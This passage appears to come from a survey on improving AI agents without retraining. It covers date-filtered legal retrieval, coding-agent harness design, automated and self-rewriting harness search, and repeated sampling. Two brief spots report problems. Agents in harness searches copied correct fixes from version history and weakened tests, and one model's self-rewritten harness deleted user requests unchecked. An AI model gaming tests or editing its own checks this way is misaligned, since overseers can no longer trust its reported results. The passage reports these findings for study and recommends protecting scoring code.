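*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 115 questions about German laws that had changed after the models' cutoff. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but the law required a signed letter until the end of 2024.

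The retrieval system read the date from the question, discarded every version of the law not in force on that date, and gave the model the best matches. The table shows the share of answers that received full marks. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample of 192 answers.

| Model | Measure | No sources | Web search | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
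| GPT-5.1 | Correct conclusion | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Correct reasoning | 0% | 3.5% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Correct conclusion | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Correct reasoning | 0% | 17.4% | 51.3% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so GPT-5.1's 40% without sources is no better than guessing. Claude's lower score partly reflects 22 refusals, which the instructions allowed. For GPT-5.1, retrieval closed 72% of the gap to a perfect score on conclusions, but only half the gap on reasoning. The test had no comparison questions about unchanged law, so some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with outdated knowledge.

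Web search helped less than retrieval, partly because it tends to return recent text. Prior and colleagues also asked about past events governed by an older version of the law. GPT-5.2 reached the right conclusion on 46.9% of these questions with web search, compared with 49.6% without any sources and 72.6% with retrieval. Its accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the date filter from their retrieval system.

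Retrieval helped less when an answer depended on several provisions that had changed at different times. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right conclusion on 79% of such questions, but its reasoning was fully correct on only 37%. Retrieval also depends on people keeping the documents current. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past laws, so the researchers relied on a private website.

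The alternative is to put new facts into the weights, which is difficult. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on twenty facts, one after another. The model lost access to many of the earlier facts under one form of training, and its general performance declined. It could still use the facts when they were in the prompt.

Training on recent text may still add something that retrieval cannot. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued the pre-training of six small models on newer web pages, then tested them on events after the last of those pages. Five of the six improved, even though no document in the training data could have contained the answers. The average gain was small, at 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

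## Agent harnesses for software engineering

Fixing a bug can take a coding agent dozens of tool calls, and each call depends on the results of earlier ones. Software engineering is a good place to measure how much the harness matters, because automated tests can score the finished work.

### One task from start to finish

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its harness with a bug in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. SymPy's equation solver classified some equations without checking that all their powers were the same.

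The harness first gives the model the bug report, the available commands, the required format for replies and a demonstration. Without these, the model might describe a fix instead of making one, or write a command that the harness can't read. If a reply is still malformed, the harness returns an error message and prompts the model to try again.

The model usually starts by writing a short script that triggers the bug, or by searching for the code responsible. An ordinary command-line search can add many irrelevant lines to the model's input. To avoid this, SWE-agent's search tool returns at most 50 results. If there are more, it returns none and suggests a narrower search.

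The model then opens the file, which is 3,093 lines long, in a viewer that shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time. The model submits an edit that replaces lines 404 to 407 and adds the missing check, and the harness tests the new code for syntax errors. If it finds one, it discards the edit and shows the model the error, which prevents one misplaced bracket from causing a string of failed repairs.

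Next, the model reruns the script, reads the output and edits the code again if the bug remains. Most of the run consists of this loop. Each result lengthens the conversation, and old results may show code that the model has since changed. SWE-agent's history management keeps the last five results in full and reduces each older one to a single line, which leaves room for more steps and keeps outdated code out of the model's input.

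A run normally ends when the model submits its changes. To keep unsuccessful runs from continuing indefinitely, SWE-agent submits whatever edits exist once a task has cost $4. It would probably have solved few more tasks with a higher limit, since successful runs took a median of 12 steps and $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52. A model can also stop too early, so some harnesses send it back to test its work before they accept the result.

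### SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

SWE-bench has 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset screened by people, and Epoch AI notes that most of its problems would take an engineer less than an hour.

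The original fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Exposure to the answers matters less when researchers compare two harnesses around the same model, because the model has seen the same material in both cases.

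Terminal-Bench tests how well agents work on a command line. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in areas such as machine learning, debugging and biology. The Terminal-Bench (2026) announcement of version 2.1 reports faults in some of them. Nine relied on outside resources that had since changed, and eight gave the agent too few computing resources for at least one valid solution. Version 3.0 has 74 harder tasks. The Terminal-Bench site lists each model in the first results with its harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness ranks first with 34.4%.

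### How much each part contributes

SWE-agent was an early demonstration that the design of a model's tools matters. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 33 of the 300 tasks with an ordinary Linux command line and 54 with SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the harness at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No demonstration in the instructions | 16.3% |
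| No special search tool | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% |

A badly designed search tool was worse than none. When results appeared one at a time, the model tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or filled its context window. The syntax check helped because failed edits tend to lead to more failures. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but 57.2% after one failed attempt.

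Yang and colleagues ran the complete SWE-agent six times on these tasks. The average score varied little, although the set of solved tasks changed considerably. Yang and colleagues report only one score for each variant, so a difference of two or three points (six to nine tasks) may be due to chance.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with much stronger models, adding parts to mini-SWE-agent. Their benchmark was ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 with the basic harness, and dedicated tools for finding, reading and changing files added 4.6 points.

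Subagents made the largest difference, adding 5.9 points. A subagent is a separate series of calls to a model, with a fresh history and a narrower job. These subagents studied the original program, compared the new version with it and reviewed the final submission. Subagents with more generic jobs, such as requirements analysis and architecture design, lowered the score. With all the parts together, the score reached 50.3, close to the 52.3 the same model reached in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues report no repeat runs.

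The full harness also changed how thoroughly the agent investigated. When rebuilding jq, a data-processing program, the agent ran the original 133 times in the basic harness and passed 25% of the tests. In the full harness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On calcurse, a calendar program, the agent investigated too little in the basic harness. With the full harness, its trial runs rose from 3 to 45, and the share of tests it passed rose from 62% to 75%.

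### Working in a small context window

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested how much a harness can help when the window is small by running the same models on the same tasks with two configurations of one harness. The control configuration showed the model the whole conversation and stopped the run when the conversation no longer fit in the window, even if the repair was unfinished.

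The modified configuration began shortening older tool results when the conversation filled half the context window. It left the four newest results intact and removed text from the middle of older ones. A result's maximum length halved each time the number of newer results doubled. In one run, a result shrank from 26,684 characters to 512. The configuration kept the task description and the model's replies in full.

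The modified configuration also checked for stalled work, such as a command that kept failing in the same way or repeated reading without an edit. When it found any, it prompted the model to try something else. A few other rules corrected predictable problems with commands. All of these checks and corrections followed fixed rules and made no extra model calls.

The main experiment used 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a context window of 20,480 tokens and a limit of 480 seconds per attempt. With Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, the control solved 43 tasks and the modified harness solved 72. The modified harness solved 34 tasks that the control did not, and failed on 5 that the control solved. The average share of target tests that a repair fixed rose from 28% to 49%.

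Lewis then used the same settings with three other open-weight models, and with Qwen3.6 at larger windows:

| Model | Window (tokens) | Solved, control | Solved, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| Devstral | 20,480 | 22 | 53 |
| Nemotron | 20,480 | 16 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8 | 20,480 | 32 | 54 |
| Qwen3.6 | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| Qwen3.6 | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

All three additional models improved, though Nemotron's gain in solved tasks could be due to chance. At the largest window, the advantage disappeared.

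A small context window makes the harness matter more because the model may run out of room before it has done any useful work. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a window of 20,480 tokens is full after ten steps, while one of 262,144 tokens lasts for about 130. With the control harness, once the necessary reading reached about 71% of the window's size, half the runs filled the window before making an edit. The modified harness raised that threshold by a factor of about 2.5. With the largest window, fewer than 1% of tasks reached the limit, so shortening the history could do little to help.

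Expanding the context window helped more than modifying the harness. The larger window raised the control's total from 43 to 102, and the modified harness recovered about half of that difference without the expansion. This comparison is approximate because Lewis collected the results for each window size at different times.

The extra solutions also required more computation. In the small window, the modified harness used 80.7 million input tokens, compared with 37.8 million for the control, largely because it kept working after the control had stopped. That is about 1.1 million tokens per solved task, against 0.9 million for the control. Both *p* and *c* in the value formula therefore rose.

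Lewis ran each task only once with each configuration, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. A 34-to-5 split is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tasks came from only 11 software projects. When Lewis treated each project as a single observation and corrected for multiple tests, the increase in complete solutions fell just short of statistical significance.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. With a 49,152-token context window, an earlier version of the modified harness raised the number of tasks solved from 31 to 72 on a set of 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks that required a lot of reading. On 183 tasks from FeatureBench, which involves building new features, it raised the average share of target tests passed from 10.5% to 19.6%, but the number of complete solutions rose only from 2 to 3.

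The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. Shortening occurred in 140 of the main experiment's 169 runs, while the response to stalled work occurred in only 31, so shortening probably contributed more.

Shortening the history can lower scores when the context window already has enough room. Hu and colleagues tried a more elaborate compression method with a budget of 350,000 tokens. It cut input tokens by 54% for Qwen3.7-Max and 77% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The researchers attribute the drop to missing details, since rebuilding a program depends on requirements the agent discovered much earlier. In Lewis's small window, by contrast, a run that kept every detail often had to stop.

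### Improving a harness by studying its failures

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, improved its coding agent by looking for patterns in failed runs. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about 12 more tasks out of 89, with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex.

LangChain recorded every step of the agent's work and used other agents to analyse the errors and suggest changes, which a person could then review. (Agents can also write the new harness themselves.) The most common failure was that the model wrote a solution, reread it, judged it correct and stopped without testing it. LangChain made these changes:

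| Problem | Change to the harness |
|---|---|
| Stopping without testing | Instructions to plan, build, test and fix, and a reminder to check the work before finishing |
| Errors in finding files and programs | A map of nearby folders and a list of installed tools at the start |
| Code that fails automated tests | Instructions to follow file paths exactly and test unusual cases |
| Running out of time | Warnings about the time limit |
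| Repeating slight variations of a failed fix | A suggestion to reconsider after many edits to the same file |
| Spending too long on reasoning | The highest reasoning level for planning and final checks, and a lower one in between |

Using the highest reasoning level throughout gave a lower score (53.9%) than using the next level down (63.6%), because many runs timed out.

LangChain developed these changes on the same benchmark it used to measure the gain. Advice about exact file paths and time limits may help less in ordinary programming, where nobody imposes a strict time limit and a person can ask for corrections. Trivedy also doesn't give a separate result for most of the changes.

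The post doesn't state whether LangChain repeated the runs. The final score is probably an average over several, because no whole number of tasks out of 89 gives 66.5%. The starting score of 52.8% corresponds to 47 tasks, so it could come from a single run.

A difference of this size is not unusual on the same benchmark. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, GPT-5's scores on the public leaderboard range from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex.

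### Comparing complete harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses by running each with the same eight models on the same 106 tasks. Only 22 of the tasks involve software engineering, and the rest include data analysis and office work. Averaged over all models and tasks, the harness NanoBot scored 76.2 and OpenClaw scored 52.4, a spread of 23.8 points.

Yao and colleagues score each run by multiplying the share of the task the agent completed by a rating of how well it worked, so these scores are not pass rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigns the rating from a record of the run. An agent that completes 80% of a task and is rated 90% scores 72%, and a security violation reduces the score to zero. On completion alone, NanoBot reached 81.6% and OpenClaw 60.0%, so most of the spread remains when the model's rating is excluded.

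Each combination of model, harness and task ran only once, but every harness average covers 848 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. However, Yao and colleagues compared complete harnesses, largely with their default settings, so the results don't identify which features made the difference. A bigger harness isn't necessarily better. NanoBot, a deliberately small program, used the fewest tokens of the six.

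Many runs failed even though the model appeared to understand the task. In 36.4% of failed runs, the output had the wrong format or lacked a required part. In 24.6%, the agent didn't recover from a tool error or a blocked command, and in 11.1% it reasoned plausibly but never produced the required file. A harness can check for several of these mistakes.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. On a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard they cite, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The 9.5-point gain from changing the harness is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the highest and lowest of the six models.

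That comparison depends on the models being close in ability. Switching from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent added 24 points, more than any harness change in the LangChain or *SWE-agent* experiments. A better harness can outweigh the difference between rival models from the same period, but these results don't show that it can replace several generations of new training.

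## Automated search for better harnesses

A harness is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit it. In automated harness search, an agent reads records of earlier runs, writes a new harness and has it tested. The weights of the model inside the harness never change. LangChain's engineers used agents for part of this work, while the systems described here leave nearly all of it to the agent.

### How Meta-Harness works

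Lee and colleagues published Meta-Harness in March 2026. One model, *M*, does the tasks, and a coding agent called the proposer writes harnesses for it. The aim is to find the harness *H*\* that gives *M* the highest average score:

*H*\* = arg max over *H* of E[*r*(*τ*, *x*)]

Here *x* is a task, *τ* is the record of everything that happens when *M* attempts the task in harness *H*, and *r* is the score for that attempt. E stands for the average over tasks and over the randomness in the model's output. Only *H* varies. Nobody can calculate this average for every possible harness, so the system searches by trial:

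1. The researchers supply a few existing harnesses. The system runs *M* in each of them on a set of search tasks and saves the code, the scores and the full records in a folder.
2. The proposer looks through the folder, works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes one or more new ones.
3. The system checks that each new harness runs, then tests it on the search tasks.
4. It adds the new code, scores and records to the folder and returns to step 2.

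A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The researchers then measure the best harnesses on separate test tasks, if they have set any aside. If cost matters as well as accuracy, the system keeps every harness that no other harness beats on both.

The full records made a large difference. In one experiment, the median new harness scored 50.0% on the search tasks when the proposer could read them, 34.6% when the proposer had only the code and scores, and 34.9% when it had the code, scores and summaries written by a model. Testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than fits in a context window, so the proposer searches the folder and opens selected files. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round.

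In one search, the proposer's first two harnesses each combined a structural repair with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse than before. Using this history, the proposer identified the rewritten prompts as the likely cause and tested the structural repairs separately. It then added a feature without changing the existing ones, and that version was the best in the search.

### What Meta-Harness gained

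In the text classification experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, used labelled examples to match court cases to criminal charges, symptoms to diseases, and chemical products to their ingredients. The harness found by the search scored 48.6% on the test tasks, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed harness. It added 11,400 tokens to the model's input, while ACE added 50,800. Compared with ACE, accuracy rose from 29% to 45% on criminal charges but fell from 16% to 14% on chemistry. On nine other classification datasets not used in the search, the new harness averaged 73.1% and ACE 70.2%.

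The same work included the retrieval test described earlier, on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The proposer searched for a better way to retrieve solved examples, and the chosen harness raised the five models' average score by 4.7 points, to 38.8%. Lee and colleagues call all five models unseen, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the harness. The other four gained about 5 points on average, so the harness transferred to new models. But most of the gain came from retrieval itself, since standard keyword search added 3.4 points and embedding search with five examples added 4.0.

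On Terminal-Bench 2, the new harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. Terminus-KIRA, one of the hand-built harnesses the search started from, scored 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks out of 89. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the new harness scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best hand-built one. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the harness and to score it. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but such a check can miss subtler ways of fitting a harness to a benchmark.

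### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is an earlier system in which a coding agent edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program from 2003 that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each change on programming tasks. It also keeps an archive of earlier versions, so a later round can develop one of them in another direction.

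Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* why gains from this arrangement could compound. The same code solves the tasks and makes the edits, so a better file-editing tool helps with both. The Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor both rewrote their own file-editing tools.

*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a more cautious design. A fixed model analyzes groups of similar failures in its own runs and proposes small changes to its harness, each aimed at one cause. The system keeps a change only if it improves performance without an unacceptable drop on held-out tasks.

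### Overfitting to the search tasks

A search that keeps the highest score will sometimes keep a lucky one. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, give a formula for the size of this error. If *K* harnesses have measured scores with random noise of size *s*, the winner's measured score exceeds its true score by, on average, at most

*s* × √(2 ln *K*)

In their travel-planning tests, scores ran from 0 to 1 and *s* was about 0.023 for a single run through the tasks. With 26 candidates, luck could therefore add as much as 0.059. Averaging four runs halves the noise and lowers the limit to about 0.029. The researchers also measured each winner again before continuing, and one winner's score fell from 0.327 to 0.288.

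A harness can also contain rules that help only with the search tasks. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, ran several search methods on a benchmark of legal work, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both the model doing the tasks and the proposer. They then tested the resulting harnesses on new legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of office and professional work:

| Harness | Search tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks |
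|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Meta-Harness gained 3.6 points on the search tasks but only 0.9 on the other benchmarks. AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), another search system from 2026, scored slightly below the starting harness on those other benchmarks. Xia and colleagues' method, RRSI, limits how many changes the proposer can combine and tightens the limit as the search continues. It rejects changes that mention particular tasks or answers, and it accepts a higher running cost only if the gain is large enough. RRSI's harness gained the least on the search tasks and the most on the other benchmarks. It used 2.4 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.6 million for the starting harness, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

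Software engineering shows a similar gap. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested on the other 450, using GPT-5.4 in every role. AHE raised the pass rate from 54.0% to 63.0% on the search tasks, but only from 51.6% to 54.7% on the others. Their own system, which bans task-specific changes, reached 66.0% on the search tasks and 60.4% on the others.

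Another possibility is that the search helps mainly because it gives the model more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five rounds of AHE with five independent attempts in the original harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The independent attempts solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, and the AHE rounds solved 79.0%. When the researchers ran the search on some tasks and tested on 34 others, the average pass rate of three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. Five rounds is a short search, and the researchers switched off the part of AHE that looks for existing harnesses elsewhere.

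*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) likewise traces much of the gain in many settings to overfitting or extra computation. SWE-bench was an exception, with clearer signs of general improvement. In four settings, the new harness did worse than the original on unseen tasks.

Searches can exploit flaws in the test. Shah and Kathrotia describe agents that copied the correct fix from a project's version history, and others that weakened the tests. They recommend keeping the scoring code where the agent can't change it.

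Some harness improvements carry over to other models. The harness that Zhang and colleagues developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on the 450 unseen tasks. Xia and colleagues developed a harness with Gemini 3.5 Flash that raised that model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 14.1 points and the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's by 3.4 points. Both models were tested on the tasks used in the search, so the 3.4-point gain shows transfer to another model but not to new tasks.

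### Freezing the proposer too

These systems improve a model's results without changing its weights, but they don't show that progress can continue without better models. The proposer in Meta-Harness was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only after coding agents improved greatly around early 2026. When Opus 4.6 writes a harness for GPT-OSS-120B, some of the newer model's programming skill ends up in code that the older model can use.

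During a pause, existing proposers would remain available but not improve. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tested a version of this situation. A frozen model both solved the tasks and rewrote its own harness. It started with a 49-line program that offered little more than a command line and revised it in five rounds, each based on 60 new tasks from five benchmarks. The table gives average success rates on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks. The hand-built harness was Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models.

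| Model | Starting harness | After five rounds | Hand-built harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% |

The two stronger models gained about 5 points, roughly matching the performance of engineer-built harnesses. The gain for GLM-5.3-Flash could be due to chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna made its own harness worse. Luna's harness deleted old parts of the conversation, including user requests, and these deletions made runs longer. Luna attributed the longer runs to useless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The system did not catch this because it adopted any new version that ran and never checked whether that version scored better.

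Many of the problems the models fixed were basic. For GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all the gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. Its average on five benchmarks not used in the harness search rose from 58.5 to 70.9, mostly because of one benchmark on which very long search results had crashed the starting harness. Scores on the other four rose by 1.6 points on average, which could be due to chance. By contrast, more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks it had previously answered wrongly.

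It is unclear how capable a model has to be to propose useful harness changes. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which medium-sized models suggested changes about as useful as those from frontier models. Those experiments covered changes to prompts and written instructions, but Xu's models had to rewrite the whole program with nobody checking the result, which may explain why the weaker ones struggled.

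A cheaper model can still gain a lot when each attempt gives it clear feedback. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every role on a set of text-based games. Rewriting the harness raised average progress in five games from 18.9% to 33.1%. When the model could also rewrite the procedure that guided the search, the average reached 41.4%. In the hardest game, NLE, progress rose only from 0% to 0.2%, because the model played too badly to learn anything useful from its attempts.

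Wang and colleagues also let Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness while it played the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Its average score was 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it could revise only its play. The model wrote a separate harness for each game, including tools for comparing successive screens. Much of the improvement therefore came from knowledge of particular games, stored in notes and code instead of the model's weights.

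### How soon the search levels off

In Zhou's experiments, the first of the five rounds usually brought the largest gain. In the game Crafter, the best harness came from the fourth round, and the fifth made it worse. On the 50 search tasks in *Harness Compass*, the new system peaked after about five rounds, and AHE levelled off at a lower score after about 20.

Tian and colleagues published a more detailed record of 13 rounds in which a fixed proposer, Kimi K3, improved a harness for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model that had to plan multi-day trips. The score rose from 0.156 to 0.225 by round 5 and to 0.282 by round 8. It was 0.292 after round 13, but the researchers treat any difference below 0.035 as noise. They enlarged the context window after round 11, which lowered the score and makes the last rounds harder to compare with earlier ones.

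The remaining failures suggest that progress stopped because the model's planning had barely improved, even though it finished more often. The share of runs that failed by repeating themselves or running out of steps fell from 64% to 37%, while the share that failed by delivering a poor plan rose from 10% to 28%. Tian and colleagues blame the information they gave the proposer, which did not include a tally of the requirements that the plans had broken. A first attempt to supply this tally, with a different model doing the planning, produced no measurable gain.

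Longer searches give mixed results. Tian and colleagues ran one for 25 rounds with a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The search accepted only six changes, and the gain was 0.063 when they measured it again. In *BOXBOX* (2026), an agent spent 24 rounds trying to improve a harness for making programs run faster, but the resulting harness gave an average speed-up of 1.28 times, compared with 1.44 times for the original. *HarnessPro* (2026), by contrast, reports sustained progress over repeated rounds and lower running costs. All these searches were short compared with a pause lasting months or years, and a stalled search might improve again if engineers gave it new tasks or better feedback.

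## More computation per answer

A trained model can use more computation per answer by reasoning longer, attempting the same task several times, or running as several agents in parallel. Repeated attempts also require a way to choose one, such as a vote or a checker. On Terminal-Bench, five independent attempts solved slightly more tasks than five rounds of harness search, which tries to improve the software around the model. Running a model more can therefore work as well as improving that software.

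### The formula for repeated attempts

Suppose that a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.2, the chance that all *k* = 10 attempts fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one succeeds 89% of the time. Twenty-one attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 99%. If *p* is only 0.001, ten attempts give a 1% chance, and reaching 89% takes more than 2,200 attempts.

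Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran an early large test of this approach in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On a set of competition programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

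These gains are large but well below what the formula predicts. With *p* = 0.159, five attempts should solve 58% of the tasks, and 250 should solve practically all of them. Five attempts actually solved 29.6%.

The main reason is that 15.9% is an average over easy and hard tasks. If *p* is 0.39 on half of a benchmark's tasks and 0.01 on the other half, the average is 0.2. Ten attempts would then solve 99% of the easier half but less than 10% of the harder half, or 54% overall, compared with 89% if *p* were 0.2 on every task. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this pattern on mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell as quickly as the formula predicts, but a small number of problems with a tiny *p* slowed the average. A model may also be unable to solve some tasks however many attempts it makes. Brown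 and colleagues tested the Pythia family of models on the competition programming problems, and none solved any of them in 10,000 attempts.

Uneven difficulty also makes attempts correlated across a benchmark, because a task on which the first attempt fails is probably hard, so the second will probably fail too. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6 from Brown and colleagues' data. In another dataset, they found that changes in a model's success rate on the same problem between sessions added almost no correlation (0.0007). Agents may be different, since their runs can share a faulty prompt or stored data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that any such shared condition can only lower the chance of at least one success below what the formula gives for the average *p*.

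A rule of thumb in *UpSkill* (2026) counts *k* attempts with correlation *ρ* as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent attempts. At *ρ* = 0.4, ten attempts count as about 2.2, and no number of attempts counts as more than 2.5. Bay and Yearick show that this correction is exact for estimating a model's average score. But it underestimates how much extra attempts help in finding a solution, because the chance of at least one success keeps rising on every task the model has some chance of solving.

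### Choosing among the attempts

Brown and colleagues counted a software task as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's hidden tests. A programmer with a new bug has no such tests, and many other tasks have no automatic check. On the MATH benchmark, increasing attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. Among methods that had to choose an answer without knowing the solution, the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

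One such method is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer among several attempts. It works when the model's errors are spread across many different answers. If the correct answer appears 30% of the time and no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, the correct answer wins a large vote. But if one wrong answer appears 40% of the time, that answer wins instead. A large vote is then almost always wrong, even though a single attempt is right 30% of the time and ten attempts include the correct answer at least once 97% of the time.

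Bay and Yearick measured this limit by having the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct attempt each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A single attempt was correct about 27% of the time. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the accuracy of voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts.

A checker can do better than a vote, but only as far as its judgments are reliable. Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a correct program and a 5% chance of producing a faulty one that still passes the tests. If the harness keeps trying until a program passes, that program will be correct in 20 of every 25 cases, or 80%, no matter how many attempts the harness is allowed.

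Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on short programming tasks. They used a basic set of tests as the checker and a much larger set to find mistakes the basic set missed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the larger set. In many cases, a weaker model could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

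Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to faulty programs, like the loss *L* in the value formula. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if computation was free, and for some weak models it was zero. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be faulty. A proof assistant avoids this problem because it doesn't accept faulty proofs.

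A language model can also judge the attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a benchmark of 496 long tasks in search, programming, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one success by roughly half on average. But the models often failed to pick the successful attempt, and sometimes did worse with more attempts to choose from. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally didn't help.

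### Where the curves flatten

Extra computation can also make a single attempt longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. With 500 tokens of reasoning, the models solved 28.2% and 24.8% of the problems. Each additional 500 tokens helped less than the last, and beyond 12,000 tokens accuracy fell. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy levelled off with much less computation on easier mathematics than on AIME or PhD-level science questions.

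The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured these curves on stronger systems in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The harness summarised old parts of the conversation to make room, and the model could keep submitting new answers. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

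The table compares scores at the benchmark's usual budget with scores at the extended one. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
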